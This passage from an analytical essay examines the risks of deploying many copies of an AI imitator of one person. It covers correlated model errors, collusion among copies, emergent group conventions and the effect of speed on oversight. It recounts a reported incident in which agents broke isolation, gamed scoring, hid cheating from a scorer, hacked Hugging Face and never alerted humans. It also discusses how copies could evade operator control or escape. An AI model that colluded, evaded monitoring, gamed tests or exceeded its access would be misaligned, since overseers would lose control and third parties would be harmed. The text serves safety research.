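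There is some reason to take rare messages seriously. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies such inputs by sampling many outputs for each query and recording the fraction that show an unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the queries with the highest fractions, and a larger deployment receives more extreme queries. The worst of 100 queries is roughly a one-in-a-hundred case, and the worst of 10,000 is roughly a one-in-ten-thousand case. A workforce of 1,000 copies receives in a day what one adjuster receives in four years, so it will receive messages that she would probably never see in her career. We would learn little about how she handles them by observing her for a few months.

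### Adding up the divergence

KL divergence, which Cohen and colleagues use to compare an imitator with its demonstrator, follows a simple rule when there are several copies. Let P be the distribution of events when imitators act and Q the distribution when duplicates of the human act. Let x be what one copy does and y what another does. The chain rule is

D(P(x, y) ‖ Q(x, y)) = D(P(x) ‖ Q(x)) + the average over x of D(P(y | x) ‖ Q(y | x))

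where the average uses the probabilities that P gives to x. If the copies work separately, y does not depend on x, and the second term is just the second copy's own divergence. If each copy is at distance ε from the human, two copies are at distance 2ε and N copies are at distance Nε.

Suppose ε is 0.001 per working day, using natural logarithms. Someone who watches one copy for a day learns almost nothing about whether it is the real adjuster, since the odds shift by a factor of about 1.001 on average. Across all 1,000 copies, the divergence adds up to 1 per day, so watching them all shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7 in a day and about 150 in a five-day week. The workforce can therefore be easy to tell apart from 1,000 real adjusters even if a single copy is hard to distinguish from a real adjuster.

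The same growth weakens any safety claim based on the divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions by at most the square root of half the divergence. For one copy on one day, that limit is about 2 percentage points. For 1,000 copies it is about 71 points after one day, and after two days the inequality no longer rules anything out.

The total also doesn't show whether the copies' departures from the human are spread out or concentrated. Suppose the imitator matches the adjuster exactly except on one message, which arrives about once in 14,000 working days. When it arrives, the imitator always commits a harmful act that she would commit one time in a million. The divergence on that day is the logarithm of a million, or 13.8, which averages to 0.001 per day over all days. If the message reaches every copy at once, the workforce has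 about a 1.8% chance each year of 1,000 simultaneous harmful acts. Real duplicates of the adjuster who received the same message would each have only a one-in-a-million chance of acting on it, so a mass failure would be practically impossible. The joint divergence is still N times ε, just as it would be if the errors were spread thinly across all copies and days.

A safety case for many copies therefore needs a limit on how badly the imitator can do on its worst input. The cautious imitator described by Cohen and colleagues has one, because it is at most twice as likely as the human to take any given action. If 1,000 copies of it received the message, each would have at most a two-in-a-million chance of doing harm with its next action, and it would still be practically impossible for 100 of them to do harm together. But this protection depends on keeping the true model of the adjuster, and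 copies that share what they have learned would all lose that model at the same moment. Theorem 5 doesn't help with 1,000 copies, since its bound is already too loose to use for one.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured how often faithful imitators of one person do harm together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited. There are good measurements of how often language models give the same wrong answers, which is a more modest question.

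Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) made the measurement closest to copying in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions asking for a rough estimate of a quantity, and collected about 350 answers per question from each model. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591.

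A formula from survey statistics turns these figures into a number of independent opinions. If any two of N answers have errors with correlation ρ, the N answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.906, thirty answers are worth about 1.1, and so are a thousand, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. In practice, averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by just 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

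Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that this correlation arises because the copies have the same tendency and face the same question, not because their answers are linked. Once they subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors of different answers were practically unrelated. Duplicates of a person would presumably behave the same way.

Copies can also face different questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's errors on different questions tend to occur together. He detected no such pattern when he drew the answers independently, but one appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's chance choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

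Together these results suggest that 1,000 adjusters with 1,000 unrelated files may fail almost independently, while 1,000 adjusters who read the same news alert may behave almost like one adjuster. The company can partly control this by giving each copy its own seed, varying the instructions, and not sending every copy the same message on the same morning, but it can't do much about an event that all the files mention.

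Errors are less correlated when there are many ways to be wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. Among pairs of wrong descriptions in the same formal language, about 25% were wrong in exactly the same way on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Even at 10%, if 1,000 copies worked on one task, large groups of them could make an identical mistake.

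Whether copies are more alike than people is harder to establish, because few experiments include people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that responses to the same request are bound to look alike. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Some excess similarity remained after their check, but they pointed out that nobody had collected human responses for comparison.

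Forecasting allows a rough comparison between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests three models from different companies on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier work the paper cites. If this holds more widely, 1,000 different people are a poor comparison even for a workforce drawn from several companies' models, and a worse one for 1,000 copies of one model.

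### Buying from several suppliers

An operator worried about shared flaws might mix imitators from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how much this helps. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

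Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated people would agree on their errors more often than random picking predicts. But Kim and colleagues also found differences that tempting answers alone don't easily explain. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for company and architecture, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

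*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for tempting answers by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. After this correction, shared errors were still more common than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess was 0.17 for the pairs of models whose texts had the most similar patterns, as judged by a file-compression program, and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. How similar the texts were in meaning did not predict shared errors. An operator can therefore reduce correlated errors, but not eliminate them, by choosing suppliers carefully.

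Pairwise figures like these don't determine how often a whole group fails together. If three copies each fail on half of all cases, independently of one another, all three fail together on one case in eight. But with the same pairwise figures, they could also all fail together on one case in four, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, proves a general version of this point and looks for the effect in 67 models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction suggests that testing copies two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together.

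### Monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of the theory concerns hiring. If every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, they will all reject a good applicant whom it underrates, whereas if they use different algorithms, another firm is likely to spot the applicant. A firm that switches to the most accurate algorithm available may improve its own choices but make the firms' choices worse as a group.

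Kim and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated job market, with 20 language models scoring real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. The firms conduct the same number of interviews in every case, just as the 1,000 adjusters commit the same expected number of harmful acts however strongly their failures correlate.

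In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire one person, applicants who found jobs did best when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest model from each company. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but the models were also more accurate. An operator might for the same reason prefer 1,000 copies of one excellent adjuster to a mixed group of ordinary ones. That may be the right choice for routine errors, but for harm that takes many adjusters to carry out, a small gain in individual reliability cannot make up for even a 1% common cause.

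### Power through numbers

Another argument is that copies of an ordinary person could be dangerous even if nothing goes wrong with them, because enough copies would have more power than any human has held, whether or not they are clever. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) gives the best-known version, which starts from the fact that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ basic computing operations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run roughly 300 million copies for one year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and their numbers might reach billions.

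Training and running costs have changed since 2022, but the imbalance between them remains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects developers could run millions of instances of a powerful model on the resources used to train it.

Karnofsky asked what would happen if the copies turned against people, and concluded that a population of that size with human skills could win without superhuman intelligence. He set aside whether they would, which for imitators depends on the demonstrator's character. Her character may well be good enough, but the human record is less reassuring about many copies than about one imitator. Every ruler in history has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse. Copies could do most of that work themselves, so an ambitious demonstrator's copies would lack one of the main constraints on ambitious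 people.

With 300 million independent copies, the one-in-a-million rate would produce about 300 seriously harmful acts every working day, which is the kind of problem that something like a police force can deal with. If the copies always failed together, there would instead be a 1-in-4,000 chance each year of 300 million such acts on the same day, far too many for any police force.

### Whether copies would keep one another in check

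Part of Grilo's reply to Barnett, in the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's preprint, was that many imitators would restrain one another, as people generally do. This would work against a copy that fails for reasons the others don't share. If one adjuster has a terrible day, the 999 others having an ordinary day would object to what she is doing if they could see it.

The reply is much weaker when the cause is something the copies share. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of one to three systems, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. On this view, the number of instances is a poor guide to how many independent parties could restrain one another. Karnofsky likewise thought a balance of power would not help if the AI systems shared goals that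 humans did not and were willing to coordinate.

Copies that share a character can still have different goals. If the adjuster wants to be rich, each copy wants money for itself, so the copies are rivals. If she wants a certain political party to rule, all the copies want the same outcome, and none has a reason to stop another from bringing it about. Copies of one person could therefore restrain each other's private greed, but would largely fail to restrain each other from pursuing a shared cause. If the adjuster has no dangerous aims, restraint is needed only for accidents and lapses. Whether copies with the same aim would manage to cooperate depends on how they interact.

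Copies that are willing to check one another may still miss the same faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* considers a case where each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Two reviewers who err independently would both miss only 1%. If more than 1% of faults are missed by every reviewer built on the same model, then adding one reviewer built on a different model catches more than adding any number of copies. Kim and colleagues observed a related effect when they used one language model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

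Instead of running 300 million copies of an imitator of one person, an operator could recruit 1,000 demonstrators and run 300,000 copies of each one's imitator. This would restore much of the disagreement that duplicates lack, although a flaw in the training method could still affect every imitator. But it would also make a failure somewhere more likely. If the copies of each person always fail together, while different people fail independently, the chance that at least one person's copies turn harmful within a year rises from 0.025% with one demonstrator to 22% with 1,000. The change improves safety only if the other 999 groups can contain the one that fails.

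## Checking what copies do when they interact

An insurance company with 1,000 copies of its best adjuster will eventually let them talk to each other. One copy might ask another for a second opinion, hand it a half-finished file or approve its large payments. Much of what a copy reads will then come from other copies. The adjuster's records contain nothing like this, because she has never had a colleague with her own memories, phrasing and blind spots.

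The one-in-a-million daily rate applies to days when the adjuster handles letters from claimants, garages and lawyers. If half of her messages came from copies of herself, the rate might fall, because she would be getting advice from people she understands well. It might also rise a great deal, because a copy who shares her weaknesses may not notice when she gives in to them. Watching single copies for a century could not show which would happen, because a copy working alone never receives messages from other copies.

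If the imitation were perfect, 1,000 interacting copies would be only as safe as 1,000 interacting duplicates of the adjuster, and nobody knows how such duplicates would behave. If the imitation is inexact, one copy's slightly odd message also becomes part of the next copy's history. With the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed, each action can double the bound on an event's probability, and the doublings accumulate over all the copies' actions. The bound on a one-in-a-million event is therefore useless after 20 actions by the copies combined, which a thousand busy copies would take within seconds.

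### What happens after someone deviates

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give this difficulty a mathematical form. They study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns from an expert's records how to recommend actions to several people. If everyone obeys, it is enough for the mediator to match the expert's recorded behaviour. But people may disobey when they see an advantage in it, so Tang and colleagues also measure the temptation to do so, which they call regret:

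R(σ) = the largest value, over all participants i and deviations φ, of J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)

Here σ is the mediator's policy, J_i(σ) is participant i's expected total reward when everyone obeys, and J_i(σ, φ) is that participant's expected total reward when they adopt the deviation φ and the others obey. The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. Tang and colleagues prove that a learner can match the expert perfectly in every situation the expert reaches and still have a regret gap that grows with the length of the game.

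The proof uses a game in which two players share all rewards and choose among three actions in each of H rounds. The expert tells both to play action 1 at the start, which puts them on a path where they earn nothing. If the first player plays action 2 instead, the pair reaches a fork that never appears in the records, because nobody disobeyed the expert. At the fork, the expert would tell both to play action 3, and the first player could gain nothing by disobeying again. The learner has no examples of the fork and tells both to play action 1. If the first player again plays action 2 while the second obeys, they reach a path that earns one point in each of the remaining H − 2 rounds.

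In a game of 100 rounds, disobedience therefore earns nothing under the expert and 98 points under the learner, although their records are identical. Even an infinite number of records would not include the recommendation made at the fork. Disobedience is harmless in this game because both players profit from it, but if the points were stolen money, whether theft was profitable would depend on that missing recommendation. The problem disappears with a single agent, because the regret gap then equals the ordinary difference in performance.

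The records of adjusters who approve one another's payments have the same kind of gap as those of players with a mediator. Suppose the real adjuster would have reported any colleague who suggested splitting a payment to avoid a check, but no colleague ever did. The records don't show how she would have responded, so a copy might report the suggestion, ignore it or join in. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per working day of making such a suggestion, the 1,000 copies will make one about every 1,000 working days on average.

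When one copy suggests a scheme to others, how far it spreads depends on how often they join. Suppose each copy that joins approaches ten others. If 5% of those join, each member brings in half a recruit on average, and the scheme dies out with about two members. If 20% join, each member brings in two on average, and the scheme will usually grow until there are no copies left to approach. An imitator that joins 5% of the time and one that joins 20% of the time could behave identically when no copy suggests a scheme.

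Tang and colleagues offer two ways to limit the regret gap. The first requires records in which the expert reaches every possible situation with at least some minimum probability β. Standard methods then limit the gap, but the limit grows with 1/β, which can increase exponentially with the length of the game, H. Giving more weight to the situations that deviations lead to removes the 1/β factor. The second way is to ask the expert what she would recommend after each possible deviation. With either the reweighting or the expert's answers, the regret gap is at most proportional to ε × u × H, where ε is the learner's average error in the situations that deviations lead to and u is the largest loss that one wrong step can cause.

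The second remedy suits imitators better. The insurance company could let the real adjuster exchange messages with an imitator of herself, have the imitator propose something dishonest, and add her replies to the training data. An imitator that asks its demonstrator for help when unsure, as Cohen and colleagues' does, would collect some of these replies automatically. But if 1,000 copies referred 1% of their decisions to her, she would have the work of ten full-time adjusters. The company also could not record how 1,000 duplicates of the real adjuster would talk to each other, because there is only one of her.

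### Playing against one's own copy

Duplicates may cooperate more easily than strangers. The usual way to examine this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against a stranger, defecting earns more points whatever the stranger does. But if the opponent is an exact copy that follows the same fixed rule and sees the same information, the two will always choose alike, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each. A player who understands this has a reason to cooperate.

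Imitators choose with some randomness, which weakens the argument without removing it. Suppose a copy thinks the adjuster is equally likely to be the kind of person who cooperates 90% of the time in such games or the kind who cooperates only 10% of the time. If the copy cooperates, that is evidence that she is the cooperative kind, and the chance that the other copy also cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the copy defects, the chance that the other cooperates is 18%.

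| Opponent | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who cooperates half the time | 1.5 | 3 |
| A copy, as described above | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should reason like this. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which here is to cooperate. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and it recommends defecting because one copy's choice does not influence the other's. For an imitator, the dispute matters only insofar as it affects what its demonstrator would do. A faithful copy does whatever the adjuster would do on learning that her opponent is herself, but recordings of her cannot include that situation.

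Duplicates also have more ordinary reasons to cooperate. Each knows how the others think and which promises they would keep. They can also coordinate without talking. If the adjuster picks her favourite of ten filing codes 70% of the time, two copies of her in separate rooms will pick the same code at least 49% of the time. Strangers with different favourites would do so much less often. Cutting off communication between the copies therefore makes joint action harder but does not rule it out.

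This cooperation helps an operator who wants the same thing as the copies. They would share bad news honestly, leave each other enough computing time and warn each other about fraudulent claimants. It does harm when the operator relies on one copy to report another. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for testifying against the other, and if they are guilty, the public is better off when both testify. Audits, second signatures and misconduct hotlines also need people who will sometimes report each other. A company that uses copies of one person to audit each other can't rely on them to do that. It would do better to let copies of one adjuster work together and have imitators of someone else check them.

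### Habits that only a group acquires

Experiments with language models provide some evidence on whether groups behave in ways that tests of their members would miss. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested populations of 24 agents that all ran on the same model, using three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in separate runs. At each step, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter each from a shuffled list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a group.

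Every model's populations came to agree on one letter, within 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly. Some letters were more likely to win than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference at the start.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to the letters Q and M. Agents with no memory chose the two about equally often, but the populations favoured one of them. With Llama 3.1, agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The preference for M arose because agents responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The small preference for M grew in later encounters, because agents met M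 more and more often in successful matches.

The bias was thus in each agent's policy from the beginning, in how the agent responded to histories that it would never have on its own. A tester would have found it by showing a single agent those two histories, but only by knowing which histories to try. Five remembered encounters allow 1,024 possible full memories with two letters and ten billion with ten letters, and running a population shows which of them occur.

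Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could change a convention. They let a population settle on one letter, then added agents that always gave the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added. Earlier laboratory experiments with people put the threshold at about 25%, so experience with human groups is a poor guide to how stable a convention among copies will be.

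Picking letters is a harmless task, and all four models date from 2023 or 2024. None of them imitates a particular person, but Ashery and colleagues report that the effects also appear in models without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which makes it less likely that this training alone produces them. Among 1,000 adjusters, a similar process could establish a habit such as approving one garage's invoices without checking them, even if no copy showed favouritism when tested alone.

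### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against their operator's wishes happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and many went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account in August. The same month, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

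About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model. The exchange began when an agent with an impossible exercise asked for ideas, and within hours more than 50 agents were on the board. Between 30% and 40% of the exercises could not be solved in the required way. At first the agents mostly helped each other look for valid solutions, but by 10 July most messages were about ways to fool the scoring system.

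The agents soon organised themselves. Those with the same exercise called each other "exact duplicates" and formed teams. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and more computing budget left. This successor became a manager and sent around 10% of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the manager. Conventions also spread, as they had in Ashery and colleagues' letter-picking experiment. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, and others copied the idea. Agents used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, with mixed success. One gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

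Many agents accepted losses for the group's sake. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and put pressure on those that hesitated. One reminded a reluctant volunteer of its promise and argued that the information would "save hundreds". Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

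About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined, most of them quickly. They usually aimed to learn how the exercises were scored so they could hide their cheating from a scorer they wrongly believed would read the record of their work. The agents already had answers that would have earned full marks, and hundreds of them worked for days on a problem that came from a shared misreading of a research paper.

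Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases where an agent considered alerting humans. None did, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

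The investigators reached these findings with the help of AI agents, because they had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on having the agents search it. The agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The agents also ran on the other model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

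### What the incident can tell us about imitators

OpenAI's agents were not human imitators. Training by reinforcement learning may explain why they pursued a passing score so persistently, whereas a conscientious clerk given an impossible exercise would probably have said it was impossible and stopped. One OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which might account for much of what happened on the board. The investigation did not cover this, or whether particular reinforcement learning runs had caused the misbehaviour, a question that METR had earlier wanted independent researchers to examine, according to The Decoder. There is also no figure for how many of the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had never found each other.

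Reinforcement learning explains the social side of the incident less well. People join in because their colleagues have, follow whoever hands out tasks and treat a group's approval as permission. A faithful imitator would do the same. An operator can therefore assume that fewer imitators would have had a reason to start, but not that imitators would have behaved better once the first few had started.

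Human groups have one protection that the agents lacked, which is the occasional member who reports the others. Suppose one person in 200 would report such an attack. Among 1,200 unrelated people, the chance that at least one would report it is 99.8%. Among 1,200 copies of one person chosen at random, it is 0.5%. A company can improve these odds by choosing a demonstrator who has reported misconduct before. Ideally, it would also test whether she still does so when everyone around her is a copy of her who has decided to keep quiet.

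### Controlling incentives and information

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen responded to worries about large groups of imitators by arguing that the operators would control the imitators' incentives and information, an arrangement he called "a dictator's dream". If the tasks were manageable and everyone was fairly happy, he argued, imitators would have to be very unlike humans to organise a rebellion against their own interests. Managers among the imitators could use the same methods on their subordinates.

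The incentives would work through the training data. During recording, certain messages would announce real events in the household, such as a reward, so the people would learn to care about those messages. An imitator would react to the same messages in the same way, even though no reward followed. This assumes that it keeps treating them as the household did. One commenter asked whether an imitator managing other imitators would know that they were imitators, since it would then probably suspect that it was one too. Cohen replied that it would become suspicious whenever the real people would have. An imitator that worked out its situation might still want to please its operators, but it would know that the promised rewards would not arrive.

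Operators can control information only if all messages pass through them. OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, but they communicated through a shared store of software packages that they needed for their work. Cohen's imitators would have wide access as well, since the jobs he had in mind included hacking and earning money. He also preferred a flexible hierarchy, in which imitators could change who talked to whom, to the fixed trees in other proposals. This would probably make the group more productive, but the operators would have more channels to watch, and the channels would keep changing.

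Surveillance also works only if somebody can understand what it collects. Six days of expert work and a large computing bill produced a partial account of one week on one message board, mostly written by machines. An operator with thousands of imitators would have to delegate the reading to other imitators. If those were copies of the same person, the operator would again rely on one copy to inform on another.

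The appeal to self-interest is sound for imitators that have something to lose and care mainly about themselves. Several of the agents that volunteered to fail in July reasoned that they would lose little by it, because their own prospects were already close to nothing. Keeping every copy content, as Cohen proposed, would remove that motive, but it would not affect a copy that acted for a cause or for the sake of the other copies. Cohen conceded that the arrangement might contain simulated people who felt imprisoned, though he thought careful design of the training data could prevent this. If it did not, copies of a kind-hearted demonstrator would have a good reason to help each other escape.

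Cohen found it reassuring that governments have kept power over vast numbers of people. They have done so partly because discontented subjects do not know how many others would join a revolt, and nobody wants to rebel alone. A copy can find out what the other copies would do by asking itself what it would do. If it would stay loyal, the operators are more secure than any ruler has been, but if it would rebel once others did, it knows that the other 999 copies would too.

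## Allowing for speed

The insurance company could also run its 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed. This would not change the imitator's policy, π(a | h), which does not depend on elapsed time. A copy that reads a 60-page file and recommends a settlement would make each possible recommendation with the same probability whether the work took three hours or under two minutes. The theorems that Cohen and colleagues proved are also stated in terms of the number of actions rather than hours.

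This holds for work that a copy can do using only the file in front of it. But most of an adjuster's work involves garages, claimants and managers, who do not speed up when the copy does, so a fast copy soon has a history that the adjuster has never had. Faster work also leaves people less time to notice when something goes wrong, even if every history is an ordinary one.

### Risk per day of work and risk per calendar day

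The 1,000 fast copies do 100,000 working days of work on every working day of the calendar. At one harmful act per million working days, the company should expect 0.1 such acts a day. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The expected number of incidents over a year of 250 working days is 25, or about one every two weeks. At human speed, the same copies would cause about one every four years.

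The risk per unit of work has not changed. The company should expect 0.1 harmful acts from clearing a backlog of 100,000 working days of claims, whether that takes one day or, at human speed, 100 days. Risk per unit of work is the right measure for deciding whether imitators should do the work at all, since human adjusters would otherwise have to clear the same backlog. The risk per calendar day also matters, because auditors, courts and regulators work at human speed and it determines how long they have to learn from one failure before the next.

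Counting failures leaves out how long each one lasts. Suppose a copy begins to approve one fraudulent payment for each day's worth of work, and the auditors need five working days to catch it. At human speed it approves five payments in that time, and at 100 times human speed it approves 500. To limit the loss to five, the auditors would have to catch the fast copy within 24 minutes. Speed therefore raises the damage per unit of work when harm continues until somebody intervenes, even though the number of failures stays the same.

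The company could get the same output from 100,000 copies at human speed. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, Hanson (2016) expects the hardware cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. If that also holds for imitators, the two workforces would cost about the same.

| Workforce | Expected harmful acts per year | Fraudulent payments by one failing copy in five days |
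|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 0.25 | 5 |
| 100,000 copies at human speed | 25 | 5 |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed | 25 | 500 |

More copies are therefore safer than more speed when copies fail separately. If a shared flaw makes them all fail at once, the choice makes no difference, because either larger workforce approves 500,000 fraudulent payments in five days. Speed is only necessary for long tasks that can't be divided among copies, such as drafting one complicated contract.

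The company can also let its copies think fast but hold every payment for longer than an audit takes, so that the auditors can still stop a bad payment before the money leaves. The auditors would have 100 times as many files to check, so they would need help from fast imitators, preferably of someone who does not share the adjuster's weaknesses.

Some researchers count speed as a safety advantage. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines that the leading project in an AI arms race is the first to build emulations. If it is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and its emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, they have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. Computers would also seem slower to them, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they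 were testing. These are good reasons to want fast researchers if the danger comes from some other system, but if the imitators themselves are the danger, the same speedup gives them 1,000 times as much thinking time as the people supervising them.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would still be slower and its impact more gradual. They also argue that poor computer security would make emulation more destabilizing, because computing time would be easy to steal. The insurance company controls the speed of its copies only as long as nobody, including the copies, can take over more hardware.

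### When everyone else is slow

To a copy running at 100 times human speed, a garage that answers an email after one working day has taken 100 working days, or 20 weeks. The real adjuster would complain before then, and she might well conclude that the garage was hiding something. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for emulations, even a half-hour drive across a city seems to last about three weeks.

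An imitator can only tell how much time has passed from its history, and speeding it up makes that history unlike the recordings, whichever dates its messages carry. If the dates are true, the history shows 100 days of work between Monday and Tuesday, which is strong evidence that the imitator is not human. If the operator changes the dates to match the imitator's own pace, the garage seems to have gone 20 weeks without replying.

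Pausing the copy when it sends the email and resuming it when the reply arrives avoids both problems. Its history then looks ordinary, and the hardware can run other copies in the meantime. But the company's customers would hardly notice the speedup. If a claim takes 20 days and the adjuster works on it for two of them, doing her part 100 times faster saves slightly less than two days.

The company could also add some waiting to the training data by making the real adjuster wait 100 minutes for answers that normally take one minute and recording what she does. But it could not collect many examples of how she reacts to a 20-week silence.

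### Asking a demonstrator who cannot keep up

Cohen and colleagues designed a cautious imitator that asks its demonstrator for help. If a copy of it runs 100 times faster than she does, it waits 100 minutes of its own time for an answer that takes her one minute. If she goes home for 16 hours, a copy with a question waits 1,600 hours, or 200 eight-hour working days.

Pausing the copy removes the wait from its history but doesn't reduce her workload. Referring 1% of decisions made work for ten adjusters at human speed and now makes work for 1,000. The company could have hired those 1,000 people to do the claims work of the human-speed copies. The fast copies could refer only one decision in 100,000 if she is to have no more than a single full-time job.

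An operator in this position will want fewer questions. Cohen and colleagues' imitator cannot decide to stop asking, but its operator can make it ask less often by raising α, which increases the risk that it discards the true model of the demonstrator. Other imitators might have no separate rule for when to ask and ask whenever the demonstrator would have asked her manager, so their caution would depend on what people do when answers come late.

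*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence from a simulated space mission in Moscow, in which six people spent 120 days in sealed chambers. During the first ten days, when they could phone mission control without delay, they held 320 conversations totalling 11 hours. For most of the mission after that, every message took five minutes each way. When normal phone calls resumed for the last ten days, the crew held only 34 conversations, totalling 77 minutes. They also mentioned fewer problems and made fewer requests as the months passed. Supolkina and colleagues compare this with Mars-500, an earlier and longer simulation, in which the crew discovered that they could solve problems on their own without harming the mission. The crew and mission control came to distrust each other, and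 both began to act on assumptions about what the other thought.

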